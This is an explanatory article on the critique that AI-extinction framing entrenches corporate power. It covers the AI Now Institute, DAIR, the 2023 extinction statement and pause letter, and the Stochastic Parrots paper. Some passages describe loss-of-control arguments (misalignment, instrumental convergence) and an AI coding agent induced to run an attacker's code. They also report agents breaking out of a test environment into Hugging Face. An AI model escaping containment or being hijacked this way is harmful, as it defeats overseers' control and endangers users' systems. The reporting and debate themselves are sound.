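# The concentrated-power critique of AI existential-risk discourse

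## The dispute, the people in it and the terms they use

The concentrated-power critique is the argument that presenting AI policy mainly as the prevention of human extinction strengthens the few companies that control AI's inputs and draws scrutiny away from harms those companies already cause. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute and allied groups make this argument against politicians, journalists and scientists who present policy this way. Many of the scientists and campaigners they criticise reply that the danger of extinction is real, and that governments can work on it and on other harms at once.

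Both positions were public on 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No one from Meta's leadership signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories.

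The critics answered within the day, when the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) reissued a statement from two months before. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to a well-known paper on the risks of language models, says that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls for regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, was blunter in an interview for PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, and called the new warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

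The two sides' wording reflects much of their dispute. The Center's signatories attribute the danger to AI, while DAIR attributes it to people and corporations. DAIR writes "so-called AI" to keep anyone from treating the software as an actor in its own right.

The Center's press release called it crucial to address present harms, meaning the discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products and labour abuse that AI systems and their makers are already causing. In a response quoted by PopSci, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that ignoring these harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. The Center deliberately kept its statement to one sentence. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion. But the sentence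 that newspapers reprinted did not mention present harms, and that omission is a good part of what the critics objected to.

### What the words mean

An existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might therefore count, but a disaster that killed millions would not if civilisation recovered.

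People who fear such an outcome usually describe one of two routes. In one, a criminal group or a rogue state uses AI to do something terrible, such as spreading an engineered disease. In the other, people lose control of the AI system. New Humanist explains the second fear in two steps. A very capable system might have goals that differ from ours, which specialists call misalignment. Whatever its goals, more resources and fewer obstacles would help it achieve them (instrumental convergence), and humans could count as either. On this argument, the system could be dangerous without being malicious or conscious.

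Estimates of the odds are half-jokingly called p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20, while Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks it is above 10 per cent within the next decade. These are personal judgements made without a shared method. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks, and that name-calling had made the online debate tribal.

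The meaning of "existential" is in dispute. In early May 2023 Hinton resigned from Google to warn about AI, and remarked on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google had forced out in 2020, were less "existentially serious" than his. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and another former Google employee, answered him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker said that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential to the people who suffer them, and that Hinton could overlook this because those harms did not threaten him. She was using the word in its everyday sense of a threat to somebody's existence, while Hinton meant it more narrowly, as a threat to everybody's. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whose survival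 should set the agenda, and not only about facts.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even vaguer term. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes it as a loosely defined term for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that level. "Frontier model" is easier to define and refers to any of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but stopped being one as newer models surpassed it.

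Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to fit its data, and running the trained model produces a response each time someone asks it a question. Both take large numbers of specialised chips. Developers without their own data centres rent capacity through cloud services, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which are known as hyperscalers. The other inputs are data (text, images, code, records of what users do), staff who know how to train very large models, and a route to customers, such as a search engine or office program that people already use. A company may have only some of these inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have had the models and the staff but have rented much of their compute from hyperscalers that sell rival AI products.

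Critics who say that power is concentrated mean that a few companies control the inputs to large models. Whittaker described these models as dependent on surveillance data and on computing infrastructure "that only a handful of corporations control". Amodei, a prominent signatory of the 2023 statement whose company is one of that handful, has raised a similar concern, writing that after the dangers he ranks highest "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* reports that he cited the companies' data centres, models, expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

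### The organisations

Kate Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI, according to LittleSis' *AI Now Institute*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run it as co-executive directors, and Whittaker remains its chief advisor. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and is funded by foundation grants, taking no money from companies. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, on AI in 2021. Myers West summarized the institute's outlook in April 2023 when she told *Business Insider* that reform of the technology industry has to "start by confronting the concentration of power", a remark the institute reprints.

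Gebru founded DAIR a year after losing her post as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team in December 2020. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) traces her departure to managers' demand that she retract a paper on the dangers of large text-processing models. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she presented the institute as a place for research rooted in communities and free of large technology companies' influence, with funding from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. She also said there, a year before ChatGPT's release, that people had elevated AI "to a superhuman level" that made it seem inevitable and beyond control.

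The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both take extinction seriously, and the Future of Life Institute is the older of the two. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute*, and it makes grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments and the United Nations. It also works on nuclear war and military AI. In *Our mission*, the institute opposes AI systems that endanger humanity "via power concentration", so the two sides of the dispute overlap in their concern about concentrated power. The Center for AI Safety has a narrower mission, which is to reduce large-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and the training of new researchers.

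### A short chronology

The founding of AI Now and Gebru's departure from Google are the background. The public argument runs from the release of ChatGPT:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- April 2023: The AI Now Institute publishes *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, by Kak and Myers West.
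- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google, and the Center for AI Safety issues its statement.
- November 2023: Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit, where, as Vincent Ginis of VUB, a university in Brussels, recalls, delegates still discussed fundamental risks. By the Paris summit of February 2025 the talk had moved to state control.
- October 2025: Public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Daily Beast names Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, among the signatories.
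- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories ask the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development should that become necessary, Fortune (2026) reports.
- September 2026: Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace of development. At the end of the month President Trump and technology executives sign voluntary safety standards.
- October 2026: AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union hold a People's AI Assembly in New York, at which Mayor Zohran Mamdani speaks.

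### Four claims that travel together

Two days after the signing at the White House, Gebru said in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that claims of existential risk were overblown. She said executives were advertising their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when the conversation ought to be about faulty and unreliable products. She described what was really happening as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public, and said the companies wanted to police themselves to escape liability under existing law.

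That is four claims in the space of a few sentences, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The science writer Philip Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, which is a forecast about technology. He also calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more careful version of the point to *WIRED* in November 2026. According to the institute's *Press Archives*, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction and pointed to the established risk-assessment methods that engineers use elsewhere. Calling a danger unsubstantiated is a weaker claim than calling it small, but evidence about what AI systems can do, and how they behave when people try to control them, bears on both.

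One claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. Myers West said of the 2023 pause letter, in remarks the AI Now Institute reproduces, that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Lennard (2026) makes the same complaint about data centres and AI in warfare in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. One could test this claim without taking a view on extinction, by counting news stories, bills or research grants before and after a burst of warnings.

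The claim that firms profit from alarm about AI is about incentives, and people often blur its two forms. The first is that alarm may work as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds worth buying. The second is that alarm may bring in costly rules that a large company can afford and a newcomer cannot. Share prices and funding rounds are relevant to the first form, while lobbying records and the text of bills are relevant to the second.

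The claim that the framing misplaces responsibility is moral and legal, and DAIR makes it most plainly in its sentence about "people and corporations". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made it jokingly in a tweet on the day of the 2023 statement. Goudarzi quotes her as saying that when "AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" the public should do as Scooby-Doo does and pull off the mask, revealing people taking data and wasting energy. Forecasts can't settle this claim, because even if an AI system did cause a catastrophe, somebody would still have built it, sold it and decided how much to spend on safeguards.

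People can accept any one of these claims while rejecting another, and some do. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in a September 2026 statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, that the public could trust hardly anything the industry's billionaires said but should believe them that the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted strict rules that would address past and future harm without entrenching the largest firms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to the companies' power whether or not extinction is coming. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, takes long-term risks seriously and objects only that AGI and superintelligence receive an outsized share of attention.

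David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, agrees with AI Now on little else but also makes the charge of profiteering. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said on a PBS broadcast carried by TPT that Sacks accuses Anthropic of making doom-laden claims to promote its models and capture its regulators. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the firmest opponents of corporate power in American politics, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark as a guest. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to what they called his "descent into doomerism".

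A financial motive for warning about a danger does not show that the danger is unreal. Makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. The motive is a reason to check what executives say against what people with less to gain say. Ramkumar observed that the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm had no obvious stake in the company's marketing.

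The one real dependence among the four concerns distraction. Whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms is a question of fact, but calling it a distraction also implies that extinction deserves the attention less, and that depends on how likely extinction is. If Hubinger were right about a one-in-ten chance within a decade, a legislature could reasonably devote half its AI hearings to it. A critic who wants to keep the word must therefore either argue that the chance is small or show that enforcement against the companies today also protects better against later catastrophe.

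## The AI Now Institute's argument that AI is a question of corporate power

The AI Now Institute says little about how likely extinction is. Its argument starts with who owns the things that AI is made from, and it reaches extinction only later, as one of the stories that keep people from questioning the owners. Put together from four texts that its founders and staff published between 2021 and 2025, the argument runs as follows:

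1. Large-scale AI depends on scarce inputs, chiefly data, computing power and specialist staff. This is an empirical claim about how people build the technology.
2. A few companies hold those inputs. This is empirical too, and market shares and contracts bear on it.
3. People who talk about AGI or extinction present the technology as all-powerful and inevitable. This is an interpretation of what they say, which evidence can support but not settle.
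4. Audiences who accept that picture treat the companies and their technical staff as the authorities on AI. This is an empirical claim about cause and effect, and a hard one to measure.
5. Policy debate then narrows to whether to speed AI up or slow it down. This is another claim about cause and effect, which records of bills and hearings could test.
6. The companies' power therefore goes unchallenged. This is the conclusion, and it fails if somebody is challenging them by another route.

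The institute supports its claims about inputs and ownership with news reports, company deals and regulators' findings. It supports its claims about audiences and policy mostly with examples. A reader could therefore accept all its claims about ownership and still doubt that warnings of extinction have much to do with who owns AI.

### How extinction entered the argument

The earliest of the texts, Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), appeared a year before ChatGPT and dealt with the hold that technology companies had gained over research. Whittaker argued that the celebrated "advances" of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. If that is right, a university laboratory can't catch up by being clever, because it lacks the hardware. It has to get the hardware or the money from the companies, which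 gives it a reason not to annoy them. Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military's dominance shaped what academics produced and brought punishment on those who dissented. The argument thus included a worry about expertise from the start, since companies that control the means of studying AI can influence what everyone else finds out about it.

Kak and Myers West (2023), who had recently finished advising the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), turned this argument into a programme for regulators in *2023 Landscape*. Their central claim was "There is no AI without Big Tech." Companies that track what people do online have more data for building products. Kak and Myers West described the start-ups that rent computing power from these companies as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", competing with one another to be bought. Politicians who see AI as a race with China come to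 treat the companies as national assets that policy should help and never restrain.

The AI Now Institute cites press reports that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers developing possible competitors to GPT-4. This is the institute's best evidence that control of inputs gives a company control over its rivals. Microsoft was also rationing server hardware among its own AI teams, which suggests that the hardware was scarce even for a company that owned it.

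The barnacle image has held up only in part. By 2025 the AI Now Institute listed the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The last three are not among the five companies usually meant by "Big Tech", according to the 2023 report, and no larger company had acquired them. The institute responds that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. That is good evidence of dependence, but not of the takeovers that the image suggested.

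The summary of the 2023 report barely mentions predictions of catastrophe, apart from a complaint that the year's excitement was drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals". Four months later, the AI Now Institute made such predictions part of its criticism of the industry in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), written with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the campaign group Accountable Tech. Accountable Tech (2023) announced it as an antidote to self-regulation. The three groups wrote that industry leaders had "played up the long-term threat of human extinction", asked Congress for a new agency and praised slow-moving proposals, while privately lobbying against meaningful accountability.

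Executives who warned about AI in public while lobbying in private were inconsistent, but that doesn't show they gave the warnings to cause delay. A person can fear a technology and still fight a rule that would cost the company money. The groups also used the warnings themselves. They argued for putting AI companies through something like the tests for new medicines, partly on the grounds that advanced systems could "carry existential risk in the longer term". Two years later, the institute was treating such warnings as a help to the industry.

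### The chapter on AGI

The AI Now Institute makes the fullest version of its argument in the AGI chapter of *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025. It treats hopes and fears about AGI as two versions of the same story, since believing either one leads people to think the technology is supreme. The institute quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company said that the benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and the possible damage equally hard to imagine.

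The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) dates from 1997, when it distinguished general AI from expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules within a narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s, and the journalist Brian Merchant, whose history the institute draws on, found that it became "central to their marketing efforts". An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, so the term can mean a profit target as well as a scientific milestone, which makes it hard to argue with.

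The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that a goal so large and vague takes priority over every other use of money, land or electricity, because AGI will supposedly solve the other problems once it arrives. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about data centres' effect on the climate by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, reasoning that AGI has the best chance of solving it. His remark doesn't show how many people the argument persuaded. The institute points out that people selling earlier technical fixes had to explain how the fixes would work, while nobody has to do so for AGI. It sees the same reasoning in the idea that Washington will have to dismantle and rebuild the government for the age of superintelligence, and it suspects that someone will apply the idea to public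 funding for science next.

Telling investors that AGI is near also helps companies raise money. Once developers found that more data and computing power gave better models, the companies with the most of both had a lead, and they need constant investment to keep it. As a precedent, the institute cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s out of hope for new weapons and fear of Japan, and failed by its own standards.

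The precedent shows that a government will pay for grand promises about AI, but it is weaker evidence about investors in the 2020s, who had more than promises to go on. By the institute's own account, adding data and computing power has since improved AI's performance. The institute also doesn't compare what investors paid for companies that promised AGI with what they paid for similar companies that didn't, a comparison that could show whether talk of AGI attracted the money.

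The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of extinction portray flawed AI systems as all-powerful and feed the idea of a race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools out of China's hands. In its view, the result is a "Streisand effect", named after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. Alarm leads more people to see the frightening version of AI around them, which encourages them to adopt it and strengthens the companies. The institute says that those most vocal about existential risk have "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone.

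The reference to Streisand is a loose fit because, unlike her, campaigners against extinction want more attention. More importantly, the institute offers no figures on adoption and cites no study of it. The best-known warnings came in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so use of AI and alarm about it were growing at the same time. The timing doesn't show whether alarm drove use or resulted from it. The link to the China race is easier to defend, since the US government has tightened its export controls. But people can fear what a rival army could do with AI without believing that AI could cause extinction.

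The institute's charge of exaggeration depends on AI being weaker than its makers claim, and the institute supports it with a survey of researchers who doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. But the argument about power is meant to hold "whether or not the technology even works well", as the institute writes in the report's executive summary.

The chapter also claims that extinction warnings have narrowed policy to "the two poles of accelerationism and deceleration", when a much broader discussion was needed. Some of the best evidence against this comes from later in the same report, where the AI Now Institute's chapter on remedies lists what competition authorities were doing in those years. The FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and in July 2024 American, British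 and European enforcers issued a joint statement on competition in AI. Officials were therefore asking who held power in the industry while extinction was in the news.

The institute gives two reasons why little enforcement followed. Existing legal tests miss indirect forms of control, such as a cloud company's hold over a start-up that rents from it. Companies also lobby by describing any intervention as bad for innovation and for the race with China. Fear of extinction is only an indirect part of this explanation, because the institute thinks warnings about extinction encourage that race.

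The chapter ends with the question of who counts as an expert. Nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI on patients, and parents have fought the use of facial recognition on their children at school. If AGI is about to transform everything, people who understand the technology begin to look like experts on medicine and schooling too. In this story, workers are "collateral damage", when they could be advising on how their own trades should change. The institute's sharpest example is from chemistry. Researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists soon objected that the team had failed to recognise systematic errors.

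That illustrates well why knowledge of a field matters, although in this case the chemists were listened to. The institute also describes the struggle of nurses and parents as familiar from the past decade, so talk of AGI can at most have made an old problem worse. The institute doesn't try to estimate how much worse. One could compare who testified at hearings on AI, or who sat on the committees that buy it for hospitals, before and after 2022.

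The institute considers both existential risk and "technically framed bias" too far from people's material lives, so it is not asking legislators to drop extinction and take up biased algorithms instead. In 2023 it had already complained that companies acknowledged bias but treated it as a fault for engineers to fix. In both cases, it objects that the companies' own specialists end up defining the problem.

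### Khlaaf's argument from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion about authority from a different starting point. She specializes in systems whose failure can kill people, such as nuclear plants and weapons, and worked for OpenAI until 2021. In her profession, a system is safe if the risk it poses to people and its surroundings stays within a level that society has agreed to tolerate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have kept the discipline's vocabulary but discarded the agreed level of risk, which they call "safety revisionism".

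Khlaaf and Myers West take their model for handling risk from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely a system is to hurt people and how badly, while society, through elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. He regarded it as a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts decided what risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies, and the organisations devoted to "AI safety", are now making that decision themselves.

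Once society has set a limit, engineers can turn it into a requirement. On one common scale, protective equipment of the lowest grade may fail between one in ten and one in a hundred of the times it is needed, and equipment of the highest grade no more than once in ten thousand. A "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting meets its requirement.

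Khlaaf and Myers West show AI developers using the term differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a target "set based on a safety case", so the standard comes from the document that ought to prove compliance with it. Other developers propose to show that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", but give no number and don't define a catastrophe. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in the same way. In computer security it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards.

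They also object to tests of a model's general abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate covers every kind of vehicle. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is very weak evidence of whether it can help a military commander choose targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West see the greatest danger in the military's use of AI. An officer deciding whether to approve a system may read that it has a safety case and has undergone red-teaming, and assume that someone has carried out the traditional checks. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to determine how to evaluate large models, took the capabilities approach and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against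 using them in operations. In *Safety and War*, the AI Now Institute adds that courts and legislatures have mostly lacked the expertise to challenge suppliers' claims about military AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive on the change in definitions because they can compare the companies' documents with the engineering standards. It is harder to tell how far fear of extinction is to blame for hasty military adoption. They blame both that fear and the idea of an arms race, but their account relies mostly on the arms race. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." They reply, fairly, that safety engineering is what makes a power plant reliable. They also contend that speculative talk had detached the word "safety" from such work and so made it easy to mock. That may be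 so, but a politician who wanted to build quickly might have mocked any rule that slowed construction.

Starr's method is also more compatible with worries about extinction than its use here suggests. Hubinger's one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year. That equals 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, a hundred times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance over the decade would reach the limit. Anyone who believed such an estimate and applied Starr's standard would have to restrict the companies severely. Khlaaf objects to the estimate, which she regards as unsubstantiated, and to companies that announce grave dangers and then set their own limits.

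Khlaaf asks for the same kind of evidence when a company advertises its own model as dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which it presented as unusually good at finding software flaws. Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no false-alarm rate, according to press coverage collected by the AI Now Institute. The institute has also run its own tests, and in July it demonstrated that an AI coding agent asked to check open-source code for security holes could end up running an attacker's code on the user's machine. This supports a warning in the 2025 paper that such models give attackers new ways to break into systems.

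The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. To many people, this seemed to confirm the fear of losing control of AI. Khlaaf told *TIME* that such environments are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software, so the environment was never sealed. She described a task "with poor parameters" to NBC News and rejected the idea that the AI had acted without human control. In *The New York Times* on 26 October, her colleague Boyan Milanov held the companies responsible for failing to apply standard security measures.

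People who worry about losing control of AI could accept nearly all of that. They also expect careless instructions and weak containment to lead to trouble. They would add that a system that finds and exploits gaps in its containment is a hazard in its own right, and that a thorough safety case would have to cover it.

Kate Brennan, a senior director at the institute, has made the argument about power in more political terms. In a *New York Times* discussion of rules for AI companies, also on 26 October, she shifted the focus from abstract risk to harms caused by companies that, in the AI Now Institute's summary, are "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". On 4 November she told TechCrunch that an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was a private company's case for policies that would benefit it, and called it "ahistorical at best and harmful at worst". Khlaaf made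 her remarks to *WIRED* about unsubstantiated claims six days later. Brennan focuses on what speakers stand to gain and Khlaaf on their evidence. A warning could serve an AI company's interests and still be supported by evidence, and the institute's general argument gives no rule for handling that case.

### The remedies

If the problem with AI is who controls its inputs, better-behaved models won't solve it. The institute therefore aims its remedies mainly at the companies.

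The AI Now Institute prefers flat prohibitions, which it calls bright-line rules, to audits and risk assessments. Auditors depend on the company for access and usually know less about the system than it does, so the company still controls the information an audit relies on. Officials can enforce a ban without understanding the model. The institute cites Washington state as a warning. Many campaigners there wanted to ban police from using facial recognition, but the state instead passed a law, supported by Microsoft, that required audits and consultation. In 2023 the institute and its partners called for bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. By 2025 the institute was also proposing bans on using AI to deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers, and on using surveillance data to set prices and wages.

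Most of those bans restrict what companies do with AI without reducing their control over its inputs. Limits on collecting personal data do reduce that control, since data is one of the inputs. A company that can't hoard data loses part of its lead over rivals, and the public gains some privacy. The institute also wants agencies to make companies delete models trained on data they had no right to, as the FTC did in its cases against Everalbum and Kurbo.

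The institute also wants to put the burden of proof on companies, because they hold the information about their systems. They would have to show that a product works and does no harm before selling it, instead of leaving journalists and injured users to find out. *Zero Trust AI Governance* compares this to the approval process for medicines, in which about one in ten that enter clinical trials is approved. By 2025 the institute was also asking for independent testing and for a rule, reflecting Khlaaf's work, that nobody use large general-purpose models in weapons, power grids or nuclear facilities until the models have passed the traditional tests.

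This remedy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. As the three groups point out, pharmaceutical companies spend billions of dollars a year on research. A comparable process for AI would favour Microsoft over a new competitor, which is the advantage that critics of extinction talk often accuse large companies of seeking. The groups wrote that they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", after the American drugs regulator, and that tests should vary with the product. Varying the tests would help the maker of a modest tool but do little for a start-up that hoped to rival OpenAI.

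The groups also turned to competition policy. In 2023 they proposed barring the dominant cloud companies, which they named as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from owning large commercial AI products. They compared the measure with earlier American laws that separated railways, banks and telephone companies from businesses that relied on them. The institute's longer 2025 list would make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, and keep the developers of large models out of other AI markets. The US Justice Department briefly sought something similar in its search monopoly case against Google, proposing to restrict investment in AI companies before revising the request.

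Separating cloud owners from model developers follows directly from the three groups' diagnosis. They blame a "toxic arms race" on companies that own both the cloud and the models and rush unsafe products to market to stay ahead of one another. The effect on safety is less certain, because a larger number of independent developers might rush just as much. The new competition would be more careful than the old only if the bans and tests were already in force, and the groups offer no evidence on how a market broken up this way would behave.

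Data centres are the most visible input to AI, and the one that people outside the industry have some control over. A county board can refuse to approve a building, even though it has no say in what OpenAI trains. The institute wants governments to stop or slow new construction until developers meet conditions on energy, water, household electricity bills and public disclosure. It also wants them to repeal or cap tax breaks. Its reasons are partly political, since people notice their electricity bills and may be readier to organise around them than around a forecast about AI.

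A halt to building data centres would also slow AI down, so the institute is closer to the campaigners for a pause than its complaint about "deceleration" implies, although it wants local communities to decide, on grounds they can check for themselves. In 2025 it could cite pauses won by local opposition in the Netherlands and Chile, and temporary halts in two counties around Atlanta. By October 2026 Mayor Mamdani was using the People's AI Assembly to back a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. The following month Sophie Song, the institute's data-centre specialist, joined a discussion of midterm elections in which Americans had voted data centres down.

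## The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the 2023 pause letter

On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their research in its opening sentence. Their argument starts from who is harmed and who should be held responsible, whereas the AI Now Institute's starts from who owns the inputs to AI. DAIR reissued the statement in May 2023, on the day of the extinction warning.

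### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing systems.

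The institute also listed seven longer-term measures for developers and governments: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks and similar ways to tell synthetic media from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

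Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures by the night of 28 March, and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by early May. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Someone also added Xi Jinping's name, and in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) the institute blamed malicious entries and said it had tightened its checks. It also said its staff had written the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else saw the letter only when asked to sign it, so the wording is a poor guide to what any one of them believed.

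### The paper behind the quarrel

Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) whether language models, which are programs trained to predict pieces of text from the surrounding text, could be too big. The largest had grown from 8.3 billion adjustable numbers in 2019 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021, and the researchers doubted that anyone had thought enough about the risks.

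"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" counted environmental damage among the harms of large language models. It cited an estimate that one especially demanding training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It focused more on who is harmed. People in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, bear some of the damage from training ever larger English models, while nobody builds comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

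"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that even a huge collection of web pages does not represent everybody, because some people write far more of the web than others. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. Cleaning the data could make matters worse. One team threw out every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also have removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about themselves. The paper recommended collecting only as much data as a team had the resources to document, because no one can hold a developer accountable for undocumented data.

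"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models don't understand language, because they learn only from the form of words and have no access to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text having a person behind it. In the title, "stochastic" means governed by probability, and the parrot is a model that produces likely strings of words without intending anything by them.

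The Future of Life Institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, along with eleven other works, for the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". For its article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters asked Max Tegmark, the institute's president, about such citations. He answered that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that standard the citation was a mistake, because although Bender and colleagues agreed that language models can harm society, they had argued at length that the models have nothing like human intelligence.

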